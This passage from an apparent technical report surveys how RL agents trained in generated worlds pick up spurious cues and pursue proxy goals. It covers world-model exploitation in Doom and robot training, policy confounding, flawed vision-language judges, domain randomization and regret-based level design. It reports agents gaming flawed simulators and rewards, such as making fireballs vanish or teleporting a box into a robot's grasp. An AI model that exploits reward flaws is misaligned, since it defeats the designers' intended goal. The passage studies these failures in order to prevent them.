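Asking a model for originality mainly changes the surface of its answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. That version nearly tripled one measure of the spread of embeddings across all the models' answers, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. A level generator given a similar request might make the vaults stranger but still put the key inside them.

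Asking for many answers in one call works better, at least for simple choices. In *Verbalized Sampling*, the prompt asks for answers along with their probabilities. When Jang and colleagues asked for a distribution at once, either as probabilities or as a list of examples, the average gap from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers together. Tang and colleagues likewise made answer positions more even by asking for a balanced set of questions, although smaller models still struggled.

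A designer could use this ability by having the model list 20 places for the key and an ordinary program pick one at random for each level. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) instead has a language model accept or reject proposed coin flips until the accepted ones match a target distribution. This cut the average error of Llama 3.1 70B by about two-thirds. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists another method, which uses random strings as the source of randomness. Drawing the key's position at random breaks any pattern in that position, but the designer has to think of randomizing it first.

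An archive that rejects near-duplicates could strengthen a hidden regularity by discarding levels that break it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists similarity filtering among existing ways to avoid redundant samples. Suppose the archive already holds a level with the key in the vault, and the generator produces a copy with the key in the pantry. The two descriptions differ by one word, so a filter that compares them would probably discard the second level. But for an agent that has learned to go to the last room, that level is more informative than another one with the key in the vault and different furniture.

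Using several generator models helps with habits that differ between them. The five other model families that Jang and colleagues tested each had a different favourite number between 1 and 100 (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). Pooling such models would spread the choices out, but it would do little about shared habits, such as the neglect of answer D. The river metaphor dominated both a pool of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and the separate pool of 43 open-weight models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output could explain such overlaps, but they could not confirm this because many developers keep their training details private.

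Differences between generators can also become cues. Suppose one model builds stone rooms and hides the key on the left, while another builds wooden rooms and hides it on the right. In the combined set, the key is on each side half the time, but an agent can still earn full reward by going left in stone rooms and right in wooden ones.

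## Can flaws in a simulator tell an agent where the reward is?

A generator's mistakes can mislead an agent in two ways. The first is that the agent can learn to *exploit false dynamics*, earning reward through events that would never happen in a real building. For example, if any wall in a world model's simulated offices turns into an exit when pushed for long enough, the agent may learn to push against walls. The second is that the agent can use a visual artifact as a sign of where the reward is. If the walls behave normally but the model draws exits slightly more sharply than everything else, the agent may learn to head for the sharpest part of the picture.

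Only the sharpness is a spurious correlation in the sense used here, because pushing against the wall causes the reward inside the simulator, while sharpness just accompanies it. In a real office, the agent that learned to push against the wall would stand there pushing, which looks like incompetence, while the agent that learned to seek sharpness might walk smoothly up to a crisp new poster, which is goal misgeneralization. Replaying each agent's actions in an accurate copy of the same office would distinguish the two cases, since the path to the sharp exit would still lead out and pushing against the wall would not.

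An agent can benefit from false dynamics and learn a spurious cue at the same time. For example, if a world model turns a vague green glow into an exit because the agent is walking towards it, the agent gains an exit and also learns that green light marks exits.

### Monsters that never fired

The phrase "model exploitation" caught on after *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described an agent that could stop its enemies from shooting. The task is a scenario from the game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

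In their world model, one network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. Both learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside the world model.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the controller could also make it vanish by moving a certain way, though neither trick works in the real game. The controller received the world model's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

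Their remedy was to raise the sampling temperature, so that the world model's predictions became more random and harder to manipulate. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in the real game, where random play scored 210:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
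| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The result in the top row, at a temperature of 0.1, has a different cause from the vanishing fireballs. At that temperature, the world model hardly ever departs from its most likely prediction, so the monsters never fire whatever the agent does. With nothing to dodge, the controller learned nothing useful. The same sharpening can remove unmarked exits from a set of generated scenes. At 1.15, the fireballs were less predictable than in the real game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the world model was so difficult that the controller learned less from it. Scores varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 556 for the best result.

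### Exploitation in recent robot training

Much larger world models have the same weakness. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot learning to pick up a box in a world model trained on 16.5 hours of play data. The policy learned to move a hand into a lifting pose, which made the simulated box teleport into the robot's grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot, where this failed, and used the recordings to correct the world model.

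Less dramatic errors can also matter. In *PlayWorld* (2026), several baseline policies partly collapsed into actions that made little sense in reality but earned high reward in the world model. A small error in depth or contact can make a failed grasp succeed in the model, and training then favours grasps that succeed only there. *PlayWorld* recommends checking the policy on a real robot and stopping training early.

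A world model can also become less accurate as the policy improves. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, explains that errors compound along the paths the policy chooses, and that a fixed simulator fails most often in states the policy reaches only after it has changed. One system it covers, World-VLA-Loop, therefore keeps retraining the world model on the updated policy's attempts. *HaWMPO* (2026) instead gives segments with severe hallucinations less influence on the policy's training. According to *WoVR+* (2026), existing methods either don't address reliability explicitly or address one reliability problem at a time.

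*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a sufficiently good model would be safe. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true dynamics T, and let T′ be the world model's dynamics. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′)  and  J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The policy that is worse in reality then gets the higher return in the world model. The paper proves that such a reversal exists whenever policies rank differently under the two sets of dynamics and neither set gives every policy the same return. This holds for the set of all stationary policies (those that follow the same rule at every time step) and even for the set of near-optimal ones. The theorem is less alarming than the title, because it assumes that the rankings differ and shows that the difference can't consist only of ties. It doesn't show that training will find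 the reversal or that the reversal is large.

The size depends on the model's accuracy and on how far ahead rewards matter. Let δ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that T and T′ give to any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no pair of policies can be reversed by more than ε in both worlds as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

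For the exit-finding agent with γ = 0.99, ruling out reversals larger than 0.1 would require δ to be about 1 in 100,000. This is a worst-case guarantee for worlds with finitely many states and actions. It offers little reassurance about video models because their frames hardly ever match real ones exactly. However, a particular agent may do far better than the worst case.

The paper also suggests that goal misgeneralization can be viewed as exploitation if the training worlds are treated as a model of where the agent will later act. The two problems still need different fixes, because correcting the physics of the box removes the teleporting trick, but even perfect physics would leave the coin at the end of every CoinRun level.

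### A timer that tracks progress

Some artifacts give an agent information without changing what its actions do. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving right. Maps of the pixels that most affected the policy highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. The game is deterministic, so the time on the clock tends to correlate with the character's position in the level. The background scrolls as the character moves, so it also tracks progress.

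An agent shown only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the training target of 5,000 points, so the timer was enough to succeed in training. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training improved performance on 11 new levels only modestly. The average score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between training runs.

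The Sonic agents could use the timer to work out where they were. On a new level, this would make them jump at the wrong moments, which is a failure of capability because they were not pursuing the timer itself. A similar cue would give an agent a wrong goal if it indicated where to go.

Song and colleagues describe the agent's view of a state s in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f(s) is a presentation of the state that stays the same in every level, g_θ(s) is one that changes between levels, and h combines the two into one image. Within a single level, an agent can use either presentation or a mixture of both. In a simple linear control problem, the gap between training and test performance grew as the researchers added level-specific numbers to the observation, while larger networks tended to narrow it.

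An artifact that a generator puts in every level, such as exits that are slightly too sharp, behaves like part of f. Testing an agent on new levels from the same generator would not reveal that it depends on the artifact, because those levels contain it too.

### Correlations that the agent creates

An agent can create a correlation that the training world doesn't contain. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023) and demonstrate it in a small T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then has to reach the goal of that colour at the far end. It gets a reward of 1 for the right goal and a penalty of 1 for the wrong one. The signal disappears after the first step, but the agent can remember it.

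Two equally short routes lead through the maze. An agent that has learned the task takes the upper route after one signal and the lower route after the other. From then on it can forget the signal, because its own position reveals which one it saw. Let L be the agent's location. Under the learned policy π,

R^π(L = green goal) = 1,  but  R^π(do(L = green goal)) = ±1.

The operator do(·) means that someone sets the location by intervention, regardless of the signal. The reward then depends on a signal that the agent has stopped using.

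To test this, the researchers added ice that pushes the agent from one route to the other. Agents trained with PPO, the algorithm used to train the CoinRun agents, at first got better at the icy maze, then got worse once they had settled on fixed routes. Agents trained with DQN, which learns from a store of earlier experiences, kept choosing correctly when the store held 100,000 experiences but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also prevented the decline. Random noise was not enough in another task, where an agent had to collect a key before going to a door.

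A designer who checked this maze for a correlation between location and the right goal would find none, because the correlation exists only in the agent's own trajectories. Suau and colleagues chose simple grid worlds to illustrate the mechanism and do not claim to show how common it is in realistic settings. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, cites five earlier studies that report evidence of the mechanism.

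The PPO agents acquired the habit late, after they had mastered the ordinary maze. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, report a similar dependence on competence in language-model agents that use tools such as web search. When a cue that had accompanied a tool in training appeared in a problem that didn't need the tool, the rate of needless calls rose by up to 39%, but only if the agent had already learned to use the tool reliably. An agent could therefore pass a test for shortcuts early in training and still learn them later.

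### Cues that a generator might add

A learned generator could add cues that designers would not think to look for. The three examples below are hypotheses, though studies of world models support part of the second.

Guidance strengthens whatever makes an image fit its prompt. An exit named in the prompt might therefore be larger, more central or more detailed than the doors the model adds by itself. One could test this by comparing exits that the prompt mentions with exits that it doesn't.

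*WoVR* (2026) states that rollouts in a world model inevitably suffer from hallucination and from drift, meaning errors that accumulate over long runs. If textures blur a little more each second, the blur indicates how much time has passed, as the timer did in Sonic. Suppose a practised agent usually needs 40 seconds to find an exit. Exits would then tend to appear in blurry surroundings, and the agent could learn to start trying doors once the walls blur. This would also be policy confounding, because the correlation depends on the agent's usual speed. *WoVR* limits drift by starting rollouts from key frames, which might also make blur a less reliable cue. The paper provides evidence of drift but does not show agents using it as a cue.

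**Generated worlds may include objects only when the task needs them.** A language model that writes a level about finding a key will probably not add unrelated objects such as a spoon or a hat. If the key is the only thing in each level that the agent can pick up, the agent can get full reward by picking up whatever it can. A video model could produce the same pattern if it fills rooms with vague scenery and draws a distinct, reachable object only when the prompt names one.

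The scoreboard experiment suggests testing such ideas by training an agent on the suspected cue alone, such as a map of how sharp each part of the picture is, and comparing its reward with chance. A high score would show that the cue indicates where the reward is, but not that an ordinary agent uses the cue. Testing that requires changing the cue while the ordinary agent is running.

### When the judge mistakes the sign for the exit

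A video model has no variable that records whether the agent has left the building, so another model may have to judge this from the generated frames, as Gemini did for SIMA 2. Human judges are imperfect too. For game tasks that no program could score, the SIMA Team collected five ratings per video because raters sometimes disagreed.

Model judges make some errors that a person would spot at once. *RoboReward* (2026) examines Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It gave 2 out of 5 to another robot that successfully opened a drawer.

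Training can amplify such errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained an agent on a nut-assembly task using only rewards from a pretrained vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model had rewarded many attempts too early, and the agent learned to make more attempts like those.

The green sign could cause an error of this type. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) tested models that handle images, sound and text by asking about objects and events that were absent but often accompany what was present. It found that the models were misled by associations they had learned. *SpurLens* (2025) searches automatically for visual cues that cause such mistakes. In one example, a teething toy leads models to report a pacifier that isn't there. Neither paper tested exits or trained an agent on the models' answers, but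 a judge that has nearly always seen exits with signs could make the same mistake.

Suppose that the sign and the exit are in different places in a share d of the training levels. Let q_exit be the probability that the judge rewards an agent for reaching an exit without a sign, and q_sign the probability that it rewards one for reaching a sign without an exit. If exit-seeking and sign-seeking agents are otherwise equally successful, the exit-seeker's average advantage is

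Δ = d (q_exit − q_sign).

A perfect judge has q_exit = 1 and q_sign = 0, so Δ = d, and moving the sign away from the exit in more levels favours the intended goal. A judge that relies heavily on signs might have q_exit = 0.6 and q_sign = 0.8, so Δ = −0.2d. With this judge, the remedy that worked in CoinRun would strengthen the wrong goal. Moving the sign away from the exit in 2% of levels would give the sign-seeker an advantage of 0.004 reward per level, and moving it in half of them would increase that advantage to 0.1.

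The problem is then reward misspecification, which also undermines methods that select worlds by regret, since they depend on a reliable reward. The agent's behaviour may not reveal whether the reward or the dynamics are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any reversal caused by false dynamics could also have come from a wrong reward in a world with correct dynamics. Having people score a sample of recordings is a more direct check, especially if the sample includes signs without exits and exits without signs.

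A stricter judge helps with some errors. *VLAW* (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model to decide whether a robot had succeeded, and found that it answered "yes" too often. Counting an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts. But a threshold can't correct a judge that gives "yes" a high probability because of the sign. It might also reject more of the unmarked exits, which would lower q_exit and leave q_sign high.

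Developers can also train the generator itself on a judge's scores. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) documents generated robot videos that scored highly under existing reward measures even though they violated the task. If a judge treats signs as exits, a generator trained on its scores might learn to produce signs without exits. The same judge would then reward an agent trained in those worlds for reaching the signs.

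## Does randomizing incidental features remove the problem?

If the designer suspects that the exit-finding agent is learning to seek green light, they can vary the colour of the signs. *Domain randomization* does this systematically. The designer lists the features that should not matter, gives each one a random value in every level, independent of where the exit is, and trains the agent on the resulting levels. This works well for the listed features, but the agent can still learn to pursue a feature that the designer left out, and a world model may not let the designer vary one feature without changing others.

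### The condition for success

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the method in mathematical form. Let x be the relevant properties of a scene, such as an object's position, and e the irrelevant ones, such as its texture. A renderer turns them into an image o(x, e), and y is the answer the network should give. Training minimizes

L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(o(x, e), y)],

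where ℓ is the error on one image. If y is independent of e, this encourages the network to give answers that don't depend on e.

For an agent, the corresponding condition concerns the place G where the reward is and the incidental features E:

P(G | E) = P(G).

The incidental features must carry no information about where the reward is. If the designer draws the sign's colour from eight options but always puts the sign above the exit, the colour meets this condition, but the sign's position still shows where the reward is.

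The condition has to hold for all the features together. Suppose every building has one green light and one red light, and the exit is under the green one in carpeted buildings and under the red one in tiled buildings. Neither the colour of a light nor the type of floor is enough to find the exit, but an agent that combines them can go straight to it.

Exceptions to a correlation also have to be common enough to affect training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training on a fixed distribution can leave a proxy goal in place if levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are too rare.

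### Robots trained on unrealistic scenes

Roboticists adopted domain randomization to transfer networks from simulators to real robots. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed that if a simulator varied enough, the real world might look to the network like one more variation. They trained detectors to locate a geometric object on a table from a single camera image. In each training image, they randomized the lights, the camera's position, the positions and textures of all the objects, and the number (up to ten) and shapes of the distractors. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checks, with no attempt at realism. Because the target's colour varied, a detector could recognize it only by size and shape.

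On 480 real photographs, the detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of them picked up the target in 38 of 40 trials, many of them in heavy clutter. Performance fell significantly when the researchers used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

They also tested leaving distractors off the list. When the target was alone on the table, detectors trained without distractors had an average error of 1.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for detectors trained with them. When other objects were present, the errors were 7.2 cm and 1.8 cm. Testing only on scenes without other objects would hardly have revealed the omission.

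OpenAI automated part of the method two years later. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe *automatic domain randomization*, which widens the range of each parameter as the agent improves:

1. Start with a single value for each parameter, such as friction or the size of the cube, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. In some episodes, set one randomly chosen parameter to the top or bottom of its current range, draw the others at random and record how well the agent does.
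3. Once there are enough results for that end of the range, average them. Extend the range there if the average is above an upper threshold, and shrink it if the average is below a lower one.
4. Train the agent on levels drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

If λ is the list of d parameters and parameter i currently ranges from Lᵢ to Hᵢ, the levels come from

P(λ) = U(L₁, H₁) × U(L₂, H₂) × … × U(L_d, H_d),

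where U is a uniform distribution. Each parameter is therefore independent of the others. The team trained the policy on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the real hand could then manipulate a Rubik's cube to solve it. An existing program worked out the sequence of moves. The algorithm set the ranges, but the team still chose the parameters.

The right movement depends on friction but not on the colour of an exit sign. The OpenAI policy had a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs that it learned to adjust to each environment during use. So randomizing a feature can teach an agent either to ignore it or to estimate it.

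*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually calibrate the simulator first, so that its random variations cover those of the real world. Generated worlds have not had a test as demanding as transfer to the real world, since Genie 3 produced both the training and test scenes for SIMA 2.

### Cues left off the list

A designer who randomizes only the sign's colour leaves its shape, height and position tied to the exit, so an agent that heads for lit rectangles still earns full reward. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough, but the researchers already knew which feature to vary.

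Image classifiers have learned to use a cue that hardly anyone would have listed. Many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard training set, have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that networks use the watermark to recognize cartons. Adding a similar watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 10.7 percentage points on average, and by 26.7 points for one widely used network. Models trained on much larger image collections also relied on it.

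The same researchers found that removing one cue can strengthen another. They built a dataset of city and country cars in which two cues each matched the car's type 95% of the time. One was the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and the other was an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. After ordinary training, accuracy dropped by about 15 points when only the background was misleading and by about 11 points when only the object was.

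They then used methods that reweight or resample the training images according to labels for one cue. With one of these methods, balancing the images by object eliminated the drop for misleading objects, but the drop for misleading backgrounds grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Balancing by background increased the drop for misleading objects from 11.3 to 36.4 points. Balancing by both cues reduced the drops to 4.7 and 0.3 points, but ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because balancing left very few images, since both cues were misleading in only 0.25% of the training set.

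Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a simple linear classifier. Each cue has a *salience*, s, which measures how strongly it predicts the label in training. In one version of the model, a cue that is right in a share ρ of the training examples has a salience of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). The feature that should decide the answer, which for an exit would be the door itself, has its own salience, s_door. The classifier is right if

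s_door + Σ s (cues that point to the right answer) − Σ s (misleading cues) > 0.

Both sums leave out any cue that the designer has randomized. Suppose the door has a salience of 2, the sign's colour 1.5 and its shape 3. The left-hand side of the formula then has these values:

| Randomized cue | Only shape misleads | Only colour misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
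| Colour | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Shape | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Randomizing the colour causes a new error in levels where only the shape misleads. In this model, the error occurs because the colour no longer counteracts the shape, not because the shape has become more influential. But the lowest value in the row rises from −2.5 to −1, and Alavi proves that worst-case accuracy never falls as more cues are randomized. Randomizing only the shape solves the problem, because the door outweighs the remaining cue. A designer may therefore not need a complete list of cues, provided that the strongest ones are on it.

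In Brown and Young's model of agents' preferences, a remaining cue could also gain influence, because the features share a limited total value. If the door, colour and shape split a total value of 1 equally, each is worth about 0.33. If the colour varies so much that it gains almost no value, the door and shape will be worth about 0.5 each, so the agent will care more about lit rectangles as well as doors.

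Alavi tested the predictions on photographs of cats and dogs with four added cues, such as a border and a colour tint. The network was right 99.2% of the time on images like those in training, but its worst-group accuracy, measured on the combination of misleading cues it handled worst, was zero. Randomizing all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. When Alavi randomized a cue that had been pointing to the right answer while another was still misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points. In a version with eight cues, randomizing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

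The effect was much smaller for a pretrained bird classifier, with the background and a watermark as cues. Randomizing the background lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both cues raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. These experiments all used classifiers. An agent may learn about cues differently, because its movements influence what it sees and which levels it solves.

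### A generator without separate dials

OpenAI could draw friction and lighting independently because its simulator had a parameter for each. A video-trained world model takes a prompt. If the designer replaces "a green exit sign" with "a red exit sign", the model generates the rest of the building from

p(floor, doors, sign position, … | red sign),

which may differ from the distribution for green signs. If most of the footage with red signs came from one country, the red signs may come with that country's doors, carpets and ceiling lights.

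These *entangled edits* can create the situation with the two lights. Suppose the designer prompts for a green exit sign and a red decoy light in half the levels, and for the reverse in the other half. The colours are balanced overall, but if the first prompt tends to produce carpets and the second tiles, an agent can use the floor to tell which colour to follow. An agent that learns to do this could fail in a carpeted building with red exit signs.

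An edit can also fail to change the feature. Alavi measured this in photographs, using a text-guided editor to alter them and a vision-language model to decide which edits to accept. At most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object the classifier had to recognize, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background from one type to the other. On a standard set of bird photographs, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 80.0% with generated edits and about 94% with exact background swaps. On the city and country cars, the figures were 20.0%, 72.0% and about 94%.

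These failures would not necessarily ruin the exit-finding agent's training. Suppose the designer asks for red signs in half the levels and the model produces them in only 30% of those. Signs are then red in 15% of all levels, and a smaller share of exceptions was enough to correct agents in CoinRun and in some later mazes. The failures matter more if they follow a pattern. If the model never makes the signs red in lobbies, the agent can still follow green signs there.

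An edit that changes the goal does more damage. If changing the sign also turns the exit into a cupboard door, while the reward stays at that door, the agent learns to enter cupboards. Alavi's model gives a limit on how common such errors can be. Let p be how often the correct feature identifies the right answer in training, and let R be the total salience of the cues that the designer has not randomized. The classifier still handles every combination of misleading cues if the share of bad edits stays below

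δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1),  where σ(R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−R)).

Suppose the door identifies the exit in 99% of levels. The limit is about 4% if one cue that is right 95% of the time remains, about 0.2% if two cues that are each right 90% of the time remain, and 50% if the designer has randomized every cue.

Real networks got worse gradually instead of failing at a sharp threshold, but they could be just as fragile. In the bird experiment, Alavi randomized only the background and then pasted the wrong kind of bird into 5% of the training images without changing the label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

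Automatic checks may not catch these errors. In another of Alavi's tests, a network learned to propose edits and often painted over the object itself. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, accepted 79% to 92% of these edits. Google DeepMind gives no comparable error rate for edits to Genie 4's worlds.

### Methods that need no complete list

*Data augmentation* alters images after the renderer produces them, for example by cropping them, changing their colours or covering parts of them. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes it from domain randomization, which can change the simulator's rendering settings. Augmentation works with any generator because it needs only the finished images. The alterations must leave the right action unchanged, and they can break only the correlations they affect. Randomly changing the colours of every frame stops green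 from being a useful cue, but the sign still appears above the exit, so an agent can still use it as a cue.

Broad augmentation can also shift a network's reliance from one cue to another. Li and colleagues tested CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. On the city and country cars, CutMix reduced the accuracy drop from misleading objects from 11.2 to 4.8 points but increased the drop from misleading backgrounds from 15.3 to 45.0 points. On ImageNet, every general augmentation method they tried increased reliance on at least one cue, though mostly by small amounts.

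They got better results by training a separate final layer for each type of augmentation and another layer that sets their weights for each image. The drops on the car images were then 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both together. This method does not need a label for each image, but someone still has to name the types of cue.

Another approach is to add a general penalty that discourages a network from relying on shortcuts. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) show in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that such penalties can also suppress the features that should determine the answer.

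Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, developed a method specifically for reinforcement learning. Their main example is a self-driving car that has seen heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness doesn't cause traffic. An unobserved *confounder*, such as people's daily routines, influences the traffic and ties it to the time of day. The researchers look for the policy π with the best return under the least favourable distribution of the confounder:

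max_π min_{P ∈ U} V(π, P).

V is the expected return, P is a distribution of the confounder, and U contains all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution. Ordinary robust methods often add small random changes to everything the agent observes. This noise might make the night a little brighter but would hardly ever produce a night with heavy traffic.

The algorithm can't observe the confounder, so it approximates a change in it by swapping values between recorded situations:

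1. Choose one number in the description of the current situation, such as its brightness.
2. Find another recorded situation that differs as much as possible in that number and as little as possible in the others, and copy its value.
3. Use a learned model to predict the reward and the next situation. A penalty encourages this model to use as few inputs as possible, which helps it ignore numbers that merely accompany the real causes.
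4. Train the agent on a mixture of real and altered data.

Ding and colleagues tested this on eight simulated driving and robot tasks, changing the correlations between training and testing. They scaled the scores so that an ordinary agent earned 1 in its training environment. In the changed environments, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, while Ding's agent scored between 0.61 and 1.04. Ding's agent also stayed above 0.9 in every training environment. Some agents trained to withstand random noise did worse than the ordinary agent. In one driving task, an agent trained with Gaussian noise scored 0.47, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary agent.

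The designer does not have to say which correlations are spurious, but the description of the situation has to list features such as brightness and traffic as separate numbers. The researchers tested only short descriptions of this kind. In a video frame, exchanging one pixel would not change the sign. They suggest using generative models that separate an image into meaningful factors, but this would require separate controls for those factors, which a typical world model lacks.

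The recordings must also contain the missing values, since red can't be copied from recordings where every sign is green. Swapping can also break a real causal link, and the researchers acknowledge that this sometimes lowers performance. The method worked when they altered between 20% and 70% of the data. At 1% it gave no protection, and above 80% the agent became so cautious that it did badly everywhere.

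### The cost of randomizing a useful feature

Exit signs help people find exits. If a designer places them at random, the agent has no reason to look at them, and it will search much more slowly in a building where the signs are accurate. On a floor with 20 doors and one exit, an agent that tries doors in random order opens 10.5 of them on average.

Alavi's cat-and-dog experiment shows a similar loss of accuracy. The network was right 99.2% of the time with the four added cues, but only about 73% of the time without them. A designer has to decide whether the higher accuracy is worth the risk of failure when the cues are wrong.

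For the exit sign, breaking the correlation in some levels may be enough. Suppose the sign is above the exit in 90% of levels and above another door in the rest. An agent that checks the marked door first, and searches the others if it isn't the exit, opens two doors on average and always gets out. An agent that goes to the sign and stops there fails in 10% of levels. The sign still carries information about the exit, so this does not meet the strict condition for domain randomization. But it gives the agent a reason to use the sign as evidence and to keep looking when there is no exit beneath it.

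## Does it help to train on the worlds where the agent falls furthest short?

Breaking a correlation in a small share of levels can correct an agent, but a designer who hasn't noticed the correlation can't choose those levels by hand. The agent's failures may help to find them. If the exit-finding agent follows green signs, it will do worst in the few buildings where the exit has no sign, so a program that keeps returning to the levels where the agent does worst would give it more of those buildings. *Unsupervised environment design* works this way, with an algorithm called the *adversary* that keeps choosing levels for the agent, usually those with the highest estimated regret.

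Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied this approach to goal misgeneralization and proved that it works under ideal conditions. In their mazes, existing versions of it usually did better than randomization, with one clear exception.

### Regret and distinguishing levels

Let V(π; θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ, scaled so that it lies between 0 and 1. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return in that level and the return the policy gets:

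G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

If every exit from a building is locked, an agent that fails to leave has zero regret, because no policy could do better. If the best policy would earn 0.9 and the agent earns nothing because it never gets out, its regret is 0.9.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible.

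The words "at least one" matter in a building with no green sign. No policy can reach a green sign there, so all policies are equally good at seeking signs, including one that stands still in the lobby and never reaches the exit. The building therefore counts as distinguishing, although a sign-seeking agent that wanders might still find the exit.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of distinguishing levels in training and β for their share in deployment. Goal misgeneralization is most likely when α is close to 0, and most harmful when β is close to 1.

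### Why a high average allows a wrong goal

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Real training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem is that if α ≤ ε, this policy may be one that pursues the proxy in every level:

1. In non-distinguishing levels, a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns as much as the best policy.
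2. In a distinguishing level, it may earn 0 where the best policy earns at most 1, so it loses at most 1.
3. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α, which is within the slack ε.

In deployment, the same policy loses more than βC on average.

If a generator raises the share of exits with signs from 90% to 98.8%, the remaining 1.2% have no sign, so α = 0.012. An agent that goes to signs, and stands still when there are none, loses at most 0.012 in average return. If training only gets within 0.02 of the best average return, it could produce either this agent or one that looks for exits. The theorem shows only that the sign-following policy scores well enough to be a possible result of training. Whether training finds it depends on factors the theorem doesn't cover, such as which feature is easier to learn.

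### Why a low worst case does not

The alternative objective is *minimax expected regret*, which looks for the policy whose regret in its worst level is as low as possible:

min_π max_θ G(π; θ).

Suppose training finds a policy within ε of this minimum. The second theorem is that the policy's average return is then within ε of the best in any mixture of the levels:

1. If a policy can observe which level it is in, it can do the best thing in each one. Such a policy has zero regret everywhere, so the minimum is zero.
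2. The policy that training found therefore has regret of at most ε in every level.
3. An average of numbers that are all at most ε is at most ε, whatever the mixture.

The share α no longer appears. If the adversary in the example chooses only buildings without signs, the sign-seeking agent's loss rises from at most 0.012 to as much as 1. Training that gets within 0.02 of the minimum therefore cannot produce this agent.

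Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. Any policy that stays within ε of the best return under every mixture of levels must be an approximate minimax-regret policy, however the designer trained it.

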